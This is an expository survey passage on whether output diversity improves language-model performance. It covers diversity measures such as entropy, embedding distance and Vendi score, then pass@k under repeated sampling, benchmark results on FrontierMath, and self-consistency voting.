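# The capability argument for output diversity in language models

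## What the argument claims and how output diversity is measured

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, called the prompt. It answers by drawing one continuation at random according to those probabilities, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers. Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ across repeated samples, usually from the same prompt. Training a raw text predictor to be a helpful assistant tends to reduce this diversity.

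The capability argument holds that this shrinkage makes models perform worse. A model that can try a problem several times is more likely to solve it if its answers vary, because repeating a failed attempt adds nothing. Varied answers also improve majority voting, since the majority can outvote an error only if most answers don't share it. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, the model learns more from attempts that differ than from identical ones. Someone who asks for ideas also gets a wider range to pick from if the model's answers vary. These benefits concern how well the model does its work, and they would hold even if all users had the same opinions.

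### The other case for variety

Users have different opinions, which is a separate reason to want varied models. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model could accommodate people who disagree. An "Overton" pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerable one can adopt a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as some reference population would.

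Only distributional pluralism requires output diversity. An Overton answer can be a single text that lays out every reasonable view and is repeated verbatim each time, and a steerable model can give the same answer on every draw once the user has picked a perspective. So a model could serve differing values fairly well without producing the varied outputs that the capability argument depends on.

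The roadmap's short passage on "technical benefits" makes two points about modelling people. The first is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of which answer is better, assumes that the model should fit the average preference, and so treats human variation as noise when it is signal. If six raters in ten like terse answers and four like thorough ones, a single averaged score shows a mild preference for terseness and loses the fact that there were two groups. The second is that modelling the variation may make a system easier to interpret, because one can trace a decision to its source more clearly. Neither point is about solving a problem through repeated attempts, though Sorensen and colleagues mention mathematical proof writing elsewhere as a setting where one might want several approaches.

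The claims about sampling, exploration and ideas come from other work. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a narrowed model represents fewer social perspectives and also keeps trying the same failing approach to a hard problem. The exploration claim comes from reinforcement learning research such as *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), which documents answers growing more alike during training even on questions the model has not yet solved. The concern about ideas comes from studies of open-ended writing. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real user queries with no single right answer, about 15% of which asked for brainstorming or ideas.

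### How a model comes to have a spread of answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The usual setting for changing the spread of outputs is temperature, written t. At each step, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, they keep those probabilities at t = 1. At t = 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 0.96, 0.03 and 0.004, and as t approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. At t = 2 they become 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, so the least likely token is chosen three times as often as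 at t = 1.

Temperature acts on individual tokens rather than the answer as a whole, which limits how high it can be set. When Slocum and colleagues set it to 1.4 on a preference-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, a two-sentence story about a doctor turned into fragments of code halfway through. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, tested a range of temperatures on two model families of similar size and found that translation and summary quality stayed fairly steady up to a temperature of 1.0 and dropped sharply above it.

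Training shapes the probabilities themselves, in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, and everything after that is post-training. Post-training commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning comes next and uses judgements of which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to these judgements, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Both methods normally include a KL penalty, a term with strength β that penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model. In many recent recipes, the last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks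 whether the answer is right and the result determines the reward.

The training stages are unusually easy to follow in Olmo 3, an open model family, because its developers released a checkpoint after each one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines the versions with 7 billion parameters. The base model was pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens. For the reasoning version, SFT used about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, DPO used around 200,000 preference pairs, and RLVR used about 105,000 prompts, with no KL penalty. Another branch, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Researchers use the terms "diversity collapse" and "mode collapse" for a large fall in output diversity over the course of such training.

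### What can vary

Two answers can differ in wording, meaning, strategy or viewpoint, and they often differ in one of these ways but not another. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives an example in which someone asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. One set of replies includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Not anything that important", which give the same answer in different words. Another set includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?", which also differ in meaning.

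Differences in strategy are harder to detect because two strategies can produce the same answer. A student can solve a geometry problem with classical constructions or with coordinates, and comparing only the final answers will miss the difference. Karouzos and colleagues remove the reasoning before they measure diversity, so they say that their results concern diversity of answers and not of reasoning paths. On diversity of viewpoint, they warn that a wide statistical spread does not guarantee that the answers represent different perspectives, and that a narrowing does not show which perspectives were lost.

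In the capability argument, the kind of variety that helps depends on the task. Repeated attempts at a hard problem need different strategies, voting needs errors that do not coincide, and brainstorming needs ideas with different meanings. Varying the wording adds little to any of these, but Tevet and Berant found that temperature and similar settings mostly change a text's form and leave its content largely unchanged.

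Measures of diversity also differ in which outputs they compare. Sumita and colleagues distinguish diversity among several outputs for one input from diversity across inputs, which is measured with one output for each of many prompts. A model that gives a fitting reply to each question, but the same one every time that question is asked, scores zero on the first measure and may do well on the second. Looking at one answer per prompt therefore reveals little about how much the answers to that prompt vary. The practitioners interviewed in *Beyond One Output* (2026) knew this. Before she had programmatic access, one of them recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times in the ChatGPT window, looking for rare behaviour.

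Outputs can also be compared across models. Jiang and colleagues distinguish repetition within one model from similarity between models, and report that different models often gave strikingly similar answers to the same open-ended question, even using some of the same phrases. If that holds generally, asking five models instead of one adds less variety than one would expect.

### The measures, and where they disagree

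Entropy is the basic quantity. If a model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, its entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is zero when one answer is certain and largest when all answers are equally likely. Raising e to the power H (with natural logarithms) turns it into an effective number of answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, with four options chosen by 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people. A model that matched those shares would have an entropy of 1.17, or 3.2 effective answers. A model that put 99% on the favourite and split the rest evenly would have 1.07.

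Counting distinct answers works for multiple choice, but it is less useful for free text, because two long answers almost never match exactly and nearly every sample counts as new. Researchers therefore either sort the answers into categories first or use measures that compare texts.

Of these measures, distinct n-grams takes the least compute. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the measure divides the number of unique n-grams in a set of answers by the total number. Repetition increases with length, so Karouzos and colleagues use a corrected version that divides the number of unique n-grams by the number expected by chance at that length.

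Mean embedding distance is meant to measure how much answers differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For K answers, mean embedding distance is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs.

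The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrows from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy gives the effective number of species in a population. Here is the recipe for n answers:

- Choose a similarity function that gives 1 for identical answers, and fill an n × n table with the similarity of every pair.
- Divide the table by n and compute its eigenvalues λ₁ … λₙ, which are never negative and sum to one.
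- Treat the eigenvalues as probabilities and take exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The Vendi score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to n, the number of answers, when they are completely dissimilar. It separates high levels of variety more clearly than an average distance does. If the kinds of answer are equally common and wholly different, the average distance is the chance that two random draws differ, which is 0.5 with two kinds, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight. The average flattens out as it nears 1, while the Vendi score rises from 2 to 4 to 8. Karouzos and colleagues point out that agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation when both start from the same embeddings, as they do in the Olmo study.

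Suppose a family asks what to do with a grandparent's old house, and a model answers four times: "Sell it soon." "Find a buyer." "List the property." "Cash out now." These answers repeat no words, but they all advise selling. Another model answers "Sell the house", "Rent the house", "Keep the house" and "Demolish the house". For the embedding measures, assume a similarity of 0.9 between any two answers in the first set and 0.7 in the second.

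| Measure | Four wordings of one plan | Four different plans |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 12 of 12 = 1.00 | 6 of 12 = 0.50 |
| Distinct word pairs | 8 of 8 = 1.00 | 5 of 8 = 0.63 |
| Entropy over plans | 0 | log 4 = 1.39 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Vendi score | 1.42 | 2.18 |

(When all four answers are equally similar, with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + 3s)/4 once and (1 − s)/4 three times. For s = 0.9 that gives 0.925 and three times 0.025.)

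The word counts rank the first set as more varied, and the other measures rank the second. Real data show the same split. Tevet and Berant had crowdworkers write sets of replies with either high or low diversity of content, urging them to vary the wording in both cases. Measures based on n-grams did poorly at telling the two apart, embedding-style measures did better, and human raters did much better than either. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) also reports low agreement between measures of form and measures of content. This disagreement matters for the capability argument because semantic diversity in the Olmo models fell through post-training while lexical diversity held steady or rose, so word counts alone would have missed the decline.

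The table also shows a weakness of the better measures. The family in the right-hand column got four incompatible plans, but the Vendi score was only 2.18, well below 4. The assumed similarity of 0.7 is realistic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Answers to one prompt share a topic, a vocabulary and a format, which raises their similarity.

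Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended queries and found an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, against 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers from the whole pool. They describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline, but the contrast still makes the repetition look more extreme than it is. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas also exceed 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceed it two to three times as often, so some repetition remains under this fairer comparison. Neither team measured how human writers would score on the same prompts.

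Sorting answers by content avoids the embedding problem, but it requires new decisions about what to count. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and used a language model to label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23, but this included answers that gave several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86.

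On any measure, a diversity score means little without a quality score, because random sentences are extremely diverse but worthless. Friedman and Dieng make this point about their own measure. Quality-adjusted diversity addresses the problem by counting variety only among outputs that are correct or good enough.

The other caution concerns pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Some papers, including *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, use pass@k as a measure of diversity. But if diversity just means a high pass@k, the claim that diversity helps a model solve more problems in k attempts is true by definition and can't be tested. Pass@k also rises when a model gets more accurate, even if its answers are no more varied. Testing the argument requires measuring variety separately, for instance by counting how many different answers the model gives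 (which the same paper also does), and then checking whether success rises with it.

### What has to be in place for variety to help

If a model gives the correct boiling point of ethanol nine times in ten and a different answer otherwise, the variety is a 10% error rate. The practitioners in *Beyond One Output* wanted consistency for facts and variety for creative writing.

Variety in a model's outputs is useful when a later step can exploit it. With a checker, such as a program that runs tests on code, only one of many attempts has to be right. With a vote, the right answer has to be the most common one. Reinforcement learning needs attempts that earn different rewards, so that some can be preferred over others. A person choosing among ideas needs candidates good enough to be worth reading, and the patience to read them. The experiments of Slocum and colleagues on models with 7 billion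 parameters fit this pattern. The more varied settings did worse on single attempts but better on hard problems when there were many samples and a way to recognise a correct one. When a user receives only one sample, with no selection before or after, a model does best by putting all its probability on its best answer.

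## Repeated sampling: when more attempts solve more problems

A user who can recognise a correct answer can draw many samples from the model and keep one that works. The usual measure of success in this setting is pass@k.

### The formula for one problem

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and every attempt is a fresh draw that takes no account of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

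pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | ~100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | ~100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A short run of failures is therefore weak evidence about what many attempts would achieve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives the example of a problem that a model has a 5% chance of solving on each attempt. The model is 99.9998% likely to solve it at least once in 256 attempts, but there is about a two-in-three chance that its first eight attempts all fail.

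The formula depends on the model only through p. If two models each get a problem right 30% of the time, both have a pass@10 of 97%, even if one makes the same mistake whenever it fails and the other makes a hundred different mistakes. For a given p, variety among the wrong answers or among the right ones doesn't change pass@k.

Variety can raise p on problems where the model's usual approach doesn't work. If a model always uses coordinates on geometry problems, p is zero on any problem that coordinates can't solve, and more attempts won't help. If it instead tried a classical construction in 5% of its attempts, and that worked 40% of the time, p would be 2% and pass@100 would be 87%. The success rate would fall slightly on problems where coordinates work and constructions don't, because one attempt in twenty would use the wrong method.

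The probability p that a single attempt succeeds is rarely exactly zero. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out that any model which gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem given unlimited samples. In practice, p has to be large enough that a correct answer is likely to appear within the sampling budget. If p is 1/k, pass@k is about 63%, but it falls to about 1% if p is a hundredth of that.

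The formula also assumes independent attempts, and coordinated attempts can do better than it predicts. If ten approaches are equally likely and only one works, ten independent draws find it 65% of the time, while trying each approach once always finds it. *Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (2026) applies this idea to diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it from left to right. The method penalises samples for resembling one another. On school maths problems and short programming tasks, pass@k rose faster with this method than with independent sampling, up to the 16 samples tested.

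### Estimating it, and averaging over problems

Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from samples. They draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k answers contains no correct answer:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, there are 120 possible groups of three, and 56 contain only wrong answers. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 53%. Putting the observed 20% straight into the first formula gives 49%, and that shortcut comes out too low on average.

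This estimator dates from OpenAI's 2021 paper on its Codex programming model. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the estimator needs independent draws and an n reasonably large relative to k, and warns against using the number of test cases for a single program as n. Methods that coordinate their attempts break the independence condition. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) acknowledges a slight bias for this reason, but says the effect is probably not large.

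For a set of problems, pass@k is the average over the individual problems. This average is the model's coverage, the share of problems that it solves at least once in k attempts. Two models with the same single-attempt score can have very different coverage:

- Model A always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 50%, and its pass@10 is still 50%.
- Model B solves every problem half the time. Its pass@1 is also 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9%.

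Pass@k rises steeply with p when p is small and then flattens out, so for a given average pass@1, coverage is highest when success is spread evenly over the problems. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) connects this to diversity collapse. As a model concentrates on one guess per problem, it gets each problem either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, moving from Model B towards Model A. In the paper's experiments, longer supervised fine-tuning widened this split between problems.

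A model that trails another on one attempt can therefore overtake it when both get many. *Planning In Natural Language* has a made-up example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and another with 5%, 10% and 25%. Their pass@1 scores are 53% and 13%. The paper says the second model overtakes the first at roughly 20 attempts, though by the formula it is already ahead at 11. At 100 attempts, the second model scores almost 100% and the first 70%. Real models can show the same reversal, and some base models overtake their RL-trained versions this way. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the whole curve from k = 1 to k = 256.

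How fast coverage grows depends on how many problems have a p close to zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adapts an earlier proof to show that if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−b). If p values are spread evenly, b = 1 and doubling the attempts halves the unsolved share. With b = 0.5, halving it takes four times as many attempts. Problems with p = 0 stay unsolved however large k becomes.

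### How far coverage rises in practice

Brown and colleagues measured this in 2024 by drawing 10,000 answers per problem from two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on maths word problems, formal proofs and programming contests. They also gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

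Coverage grew smoothly with the number of attempts across most of the models and tasks. A curve of the form c ≈ exp(a·k^b), where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are fitted constants, often fit well, although one model on formal proofs clearly deviated from it. Repeated attempts could also be cheap. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. These are 2024 models and prices, but several attempts with a cheap model can still cost less than one attempt with an expensive model.

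The smallest models gave the most extreme results. Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of a set of maths problems with one attempt at each and 57% with 10,000. No Pythia model solved any programming contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts. The 57% may include lucky guesses, because the scoring compared only final answers. Brown and colleagues checked 105 solutions with correct final answers by hand and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, but those came from the far stronger Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, on easier problems.

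Lucky guesses matter less on FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, because its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 attempted 290 problems 32 times each. It solved 29% on one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before: 5.4 percentage points, then 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.5. Epoch then gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. For these problems, p, the chance of success on a single attempt, could be zero or just too small for 132 attempts to reveal.

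Pooling all of Epoch's runs, across many models, raised coverage to 57%. Most of the extra models added little, since at least two of the six groups of runs that Epoch compared had solved 140 of the 165 solved problems. ChatGPT Agent was the exception, solving 14 problems that no other system had. Epoch thinks this is probably because it was the only system in the pool with web search.

None of this isolates the effect of variety. Coverage rises with k for any problem whose p is between zero and one, even without any effort to make the answers more varied. Brown and colleagues used only temperature to vary their samples, and they suggest exploring other sources of variety.

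### Changing the variety and keeping the number of samples

A cleaner test holds the number of samples fixed and changes how much they differ. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, did this by changing the language in which a model reasons before it answers. They started the reasoning with a short phrase in a language such as Hebrew or Danish, then used a second phrase to steer the final answer back into English. They drew 15 samples per question from four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

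On average, reasoning in another language raised the share of functionally distinct answers by 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points over reasoning in English. Quality scores, which another language model assigned on a 100-point scale, fell by about one to two points. Mixing languages across the 15 samples increased the variety further. The open-ended questions had no right answers, so the experiment shows that changing the reasoning language can increase variety with little loss of quality at a fixed number of samples, but not whether it solves more problems.

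Asking directly for different strategies has had mixed results. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave four models 80 maths problems, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a request for several strategies, and counted a problem as solved if any of the strategies reached the right answer. Gemini solved every problem with both prompts. GPT improved slightly and DeepSeek declined modestly, but neither change was statistically significant. Claude did worse when asked for several strategies, missing eight problems it had solved with the ordinary prompt and solving only one it had missed. Listing more strategies evidently doesn't guarantee that one of them works, but these problems were easy enough for the models that variety couldn't help much, and writing several solutions in one response isn't the same as drawing several samples.

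Slocum and colleagues come closer to the test that the argument needs, since they varied the training and compared the best of 128 samples.

### Does diversity explain the scaling?

In *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) argue on theoretical grounds that diversity partly explains why more samples help. They study minimum Bayes risk decoding, a way of choosing one answer from many. The method samples a set of reference answers from the model, scores each candidate by its average similarity to them, and picks the candidate with the highest score.

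They compare these average scores with the scores that human judges would give, and split the squared error into two parts:

error = bias − diversity.

Bias is the average squared error of the individual scores, and diversity is how much those scores spread around their own average. Suppose a candidate deserves 0.6. If two references both give it 0.4, the bias is 0.04, the diversity is zero and the error of their average is 0.04. If they give it 0.4 and 0.8, the bias is still 0.04, but the diversity is 0.04 and the error of their average is zero. Diversity can't be increased without limit because it is linked to bias, and it approaches zero as bias does.

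Kamigaito and colleagues show that adding samples doesn't by itself guarantee better selection, since new samples may largely repeat the information in the old ones. If the samples are independent given the right answer, adding more never reduces the available information, but each new sample contributes less than the last. These diminishing gains match the flattening curves that researchers observe.

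Experiments tested the theory on translation, summarisation and image captioning. On one captioning dataset, going from 4 references to 64 raised the score from 42.9 to 48.6, with each doubling adding less than the one before. On English-to-German translation, the same increase raised the score only from 85.7 to 85.9. Sampling straight from the model's probabilities usually gave the highest bias, but it sometimes beat more selective methods because its references were more diverse.

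This is good evidence that diversity matters when a system chooses by averaging over samples. It doesn't apply directly to pass@k, which involves no averaging and can't fall with more attempts. The experiments also didn't measure whether any sample solved a problem.

### Choosing the right attempt

A problem counts toward coverage if at least one sampled answer is correct, but the user has to find that answer to benefit from it.

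Proof assistants come closest to doing this perfectly. Lean, for example, is a programming language for mathematics whose software verifies every step of a proof, so one valid proof among thousands of failures is enough to solve a problem. Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, are useful but less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. They also examined 122 programming contest problems and found that the tests for 35 of them rejected solutions that were supposed to be correct.

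Without a checker, an answer has to be chosen by a vote or by a learned scorer such as a reward model. Brown and colleagues tried both on maths problems with the smaller Llama 3 model. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share solved by their best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

More samples can even make a learned scorer's choices worse. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct and rated highly, but 0.5% are wrong and rated even higher. The scorer will choose correctly only if the samples include a correct answer and none of these overrated wrong ones. This happens 10% of the time with one sample and 82% with 30, but drops to 61% with 100 and below 1% with 1,000, because a larger sample is more likely to include an overrated wrong answer. More variety could help or hurt, depending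 on whether it adds more correct answers or more overrated wrong ones. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the gains stalled but did not reverse.

Extra attempts may not help if the method for choosing among them is crude. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) tested models that translate questions into Cypher, a language for querying graph databases. Drawing three candidates and keeping the first that returned a non-empty result scored about 11% lower than a single attempt, for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. This rule kept the first candidate for 79% to 91% of the queries, so it seldom used the others. The lower score may come partly from noisier sampling, since the three candidates used a temperature of 0.7 and the single attempt used zero.

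When a checker is available, the model can also use its feedback to repair a failed answer instead of starting again. *CUDABeaver* (2026) compared five rounds of repair with five fresh attempts at fixing broken code for graphics processors. Repair worked better for four of the seven models, by up to 9.9 percentage points, and fresh attempts worked better for two, by up to 5.6. The remaining model did about equally well both ways. For smaller models, of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that repeated sampling beat two methods of self-revision with the same token budget. The better approach seems to depend on the model and the task, so rising coverage alone doesn't show that fresh attempts are the best use of the budget.

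### A current case: open problems in mathematics

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 conjectures that nobody had yet solved, all posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and reports results on it. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, which makes checking very reliable. The standard test allows one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

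OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a pre-release version, solved two of the 68. Four other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, often with more money, and across all of them it solved five. The total bill came to over $220,000, against roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list every success and give a first impression of how many different arguments the solutions contain:

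| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Different arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 1 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 3 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 3 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 1 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 1 |

The increase from two solved problems to five seems to come from a larger budget rather than from repeated attempts. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so none would have counted under the benchmark's limit. Problem 1 required the larger budget but no second attempt, since Astra disproved it during the benchmark run itself. Epoch had metered that run at another model's lower prices because Astra's weren't public yet, and later excluded the result when the true cost turned out to be $405.

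A larger budget raises p because it lets an agent test more ideas and repair more errors within one attempt. Extra attempts raise k. Epoch changed the budget, the number of attempts per problem and the agent's set-up, so its results don't show how much each of these, or diversity, contributed. An experiment on diversity would have to keep the model, the budget per attempt and the number of attempts the same, and change only how much the attempts differ.

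The failures are also hard to interpret. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures, between two and five at each, without solving any. If it had a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail all five attempts 59% of the time. Other attempts soon solved more of the conjectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. According to thezvi's blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), those proofs came from an internal model that tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

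The count of different arguments is the closest measure of diversity in these results. Astra found three different arguments for each of problems 74 and 126, but it solved both problems on every attempt, so the variety didn't increase its coverage. It solved problem 1 in only half its attempts, and both solutions used essentially the same argument.

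## Voting and ensembles: when differing answers cancel errors

A system without a checker can still return the most common answer among its samples, and this answer is more likely to be correct when the wrong answers differ from one another.

### Self-consistency

The usual form of this vote is self-consistency, which comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It has three steps:

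1. Prompt the model with a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Sample many responses at a moderate temperature, instead of taking the most likely token every time (greedy decoding).
3. Ignore the reasoning and return the final answer that occurs most often.

One of their test questions asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracting 20.

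With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. A model with 20 billion parameters improved from 4.1% to 7.3%. Most of the gain came from the first 5 to 10 samples.

The same paper has some evidence that variety was responsible. Beam search keeps the most probable partial texts at each step and extends those, which gives less varied responses than ordinary sampling. On algebra questions with the 20-billion-parameter model, a single response was right 23.6% of the time with beam search and 19.7% with sampling. With a vote over ten responses, sampling did better, at 25.3% compared with 21.2% for beam search.

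Wang and colleagues suggest that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even by different routes, while faulty ones reach different answers. Voting therefore works better when the reasoning and the errors vary, but variety among the final answers that should be correct makes it less accurate.

### What the vote converges on

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability the model assigns to it. The vote therefore settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right.

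Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time. The other 60% could be split among six wrong answers at 10% each, or all go to one wrong answer.

| Wrong answers | Correct with 1 sample | Correct with a vote of 15 | Correct with a very large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six, at 10% each | 40% | 82%, not counting ties | ~100% |
| One, at 60% | 40% | 21% | ~0% |

Pass@15 is 99.95% in both cases, but the scatter among the wrong answers decides the outcome of a vote.

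*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point with a model that is right 30% of the time, but it also states that accuracy improves monotonically with the number of samples. The second row of the table shows why that can't hold for every question. Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, for two small models, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% and 65.7% of the 198 hard science questions in GPQA Diamond. One of the models scored close to chance on this benchmark. The average score can hold steady even when most problems get worse, because the gains on the others may be larger.

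Raising the temperature doesn't reliably make voting more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters with votes of up to 30 samples. When they raised the temperature of one 7-billion-parameter model from 0.2 to 1.0, it solved more problems at least once in 30 samples, but the accuracy of the vote didn't change because the new correct answers were too few to win.

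### What voting adds to reasoning models

The gains of 2022 came from models that often got simple arithmetic wrong. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) tested the method again with newer models and found that accuracy stopped improving after a few samples and sometimes fell with more. It attributes this to newer models reliably solving many of these problems on the first attempt.

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, may also make more uniform mistakes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models, of 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off. The weights are the same in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the result. For each problem, he drew eight answers and estimated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong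 answers match:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is how many of them give the particular answer a. If four wrong answers are 12, 12, 12 and 7, C is (3 × 2 + 0)/(4 × 3), or 50%. On competition maths problems, C rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model when it reasoned, and it rose in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. The increase remained when he compared only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice.

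Across eight open models, going from one sample to eight with voting captured about a quarter of the improvement still available on the maths problems, both for reasoning models and for the rest. The gain was smaller for reasoning models, at 1.1 percentage points compared with 3.5, because they were already right about 95% of the time.

Althoubi identifies two effects that roughly cancel. Voting mainly matters on problems where fewer than half the samples are right, and reasoning cut the share of such problems from 37% to 14%. On those problems, voting produced the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for non-reasoning models. The gap is consistent with concentrated errors being harder to outvote, but it wasn't statistically significant. Weighting the votes by various measures of the model's confidence didn't help either. None of the 280 combinations he tried beat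 a plain vote after correction for multiple tests.

Reasoning before answering can also make voting more useful, because a model that answers immediately has little opportunity to reach its answer through different lines of reasoning. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked their models to state the answer first and explain it afterwards. For the eleven models that complied, voting over 30 answers changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.0 points. The other two reasoned first despite the instructions, and voting raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points.

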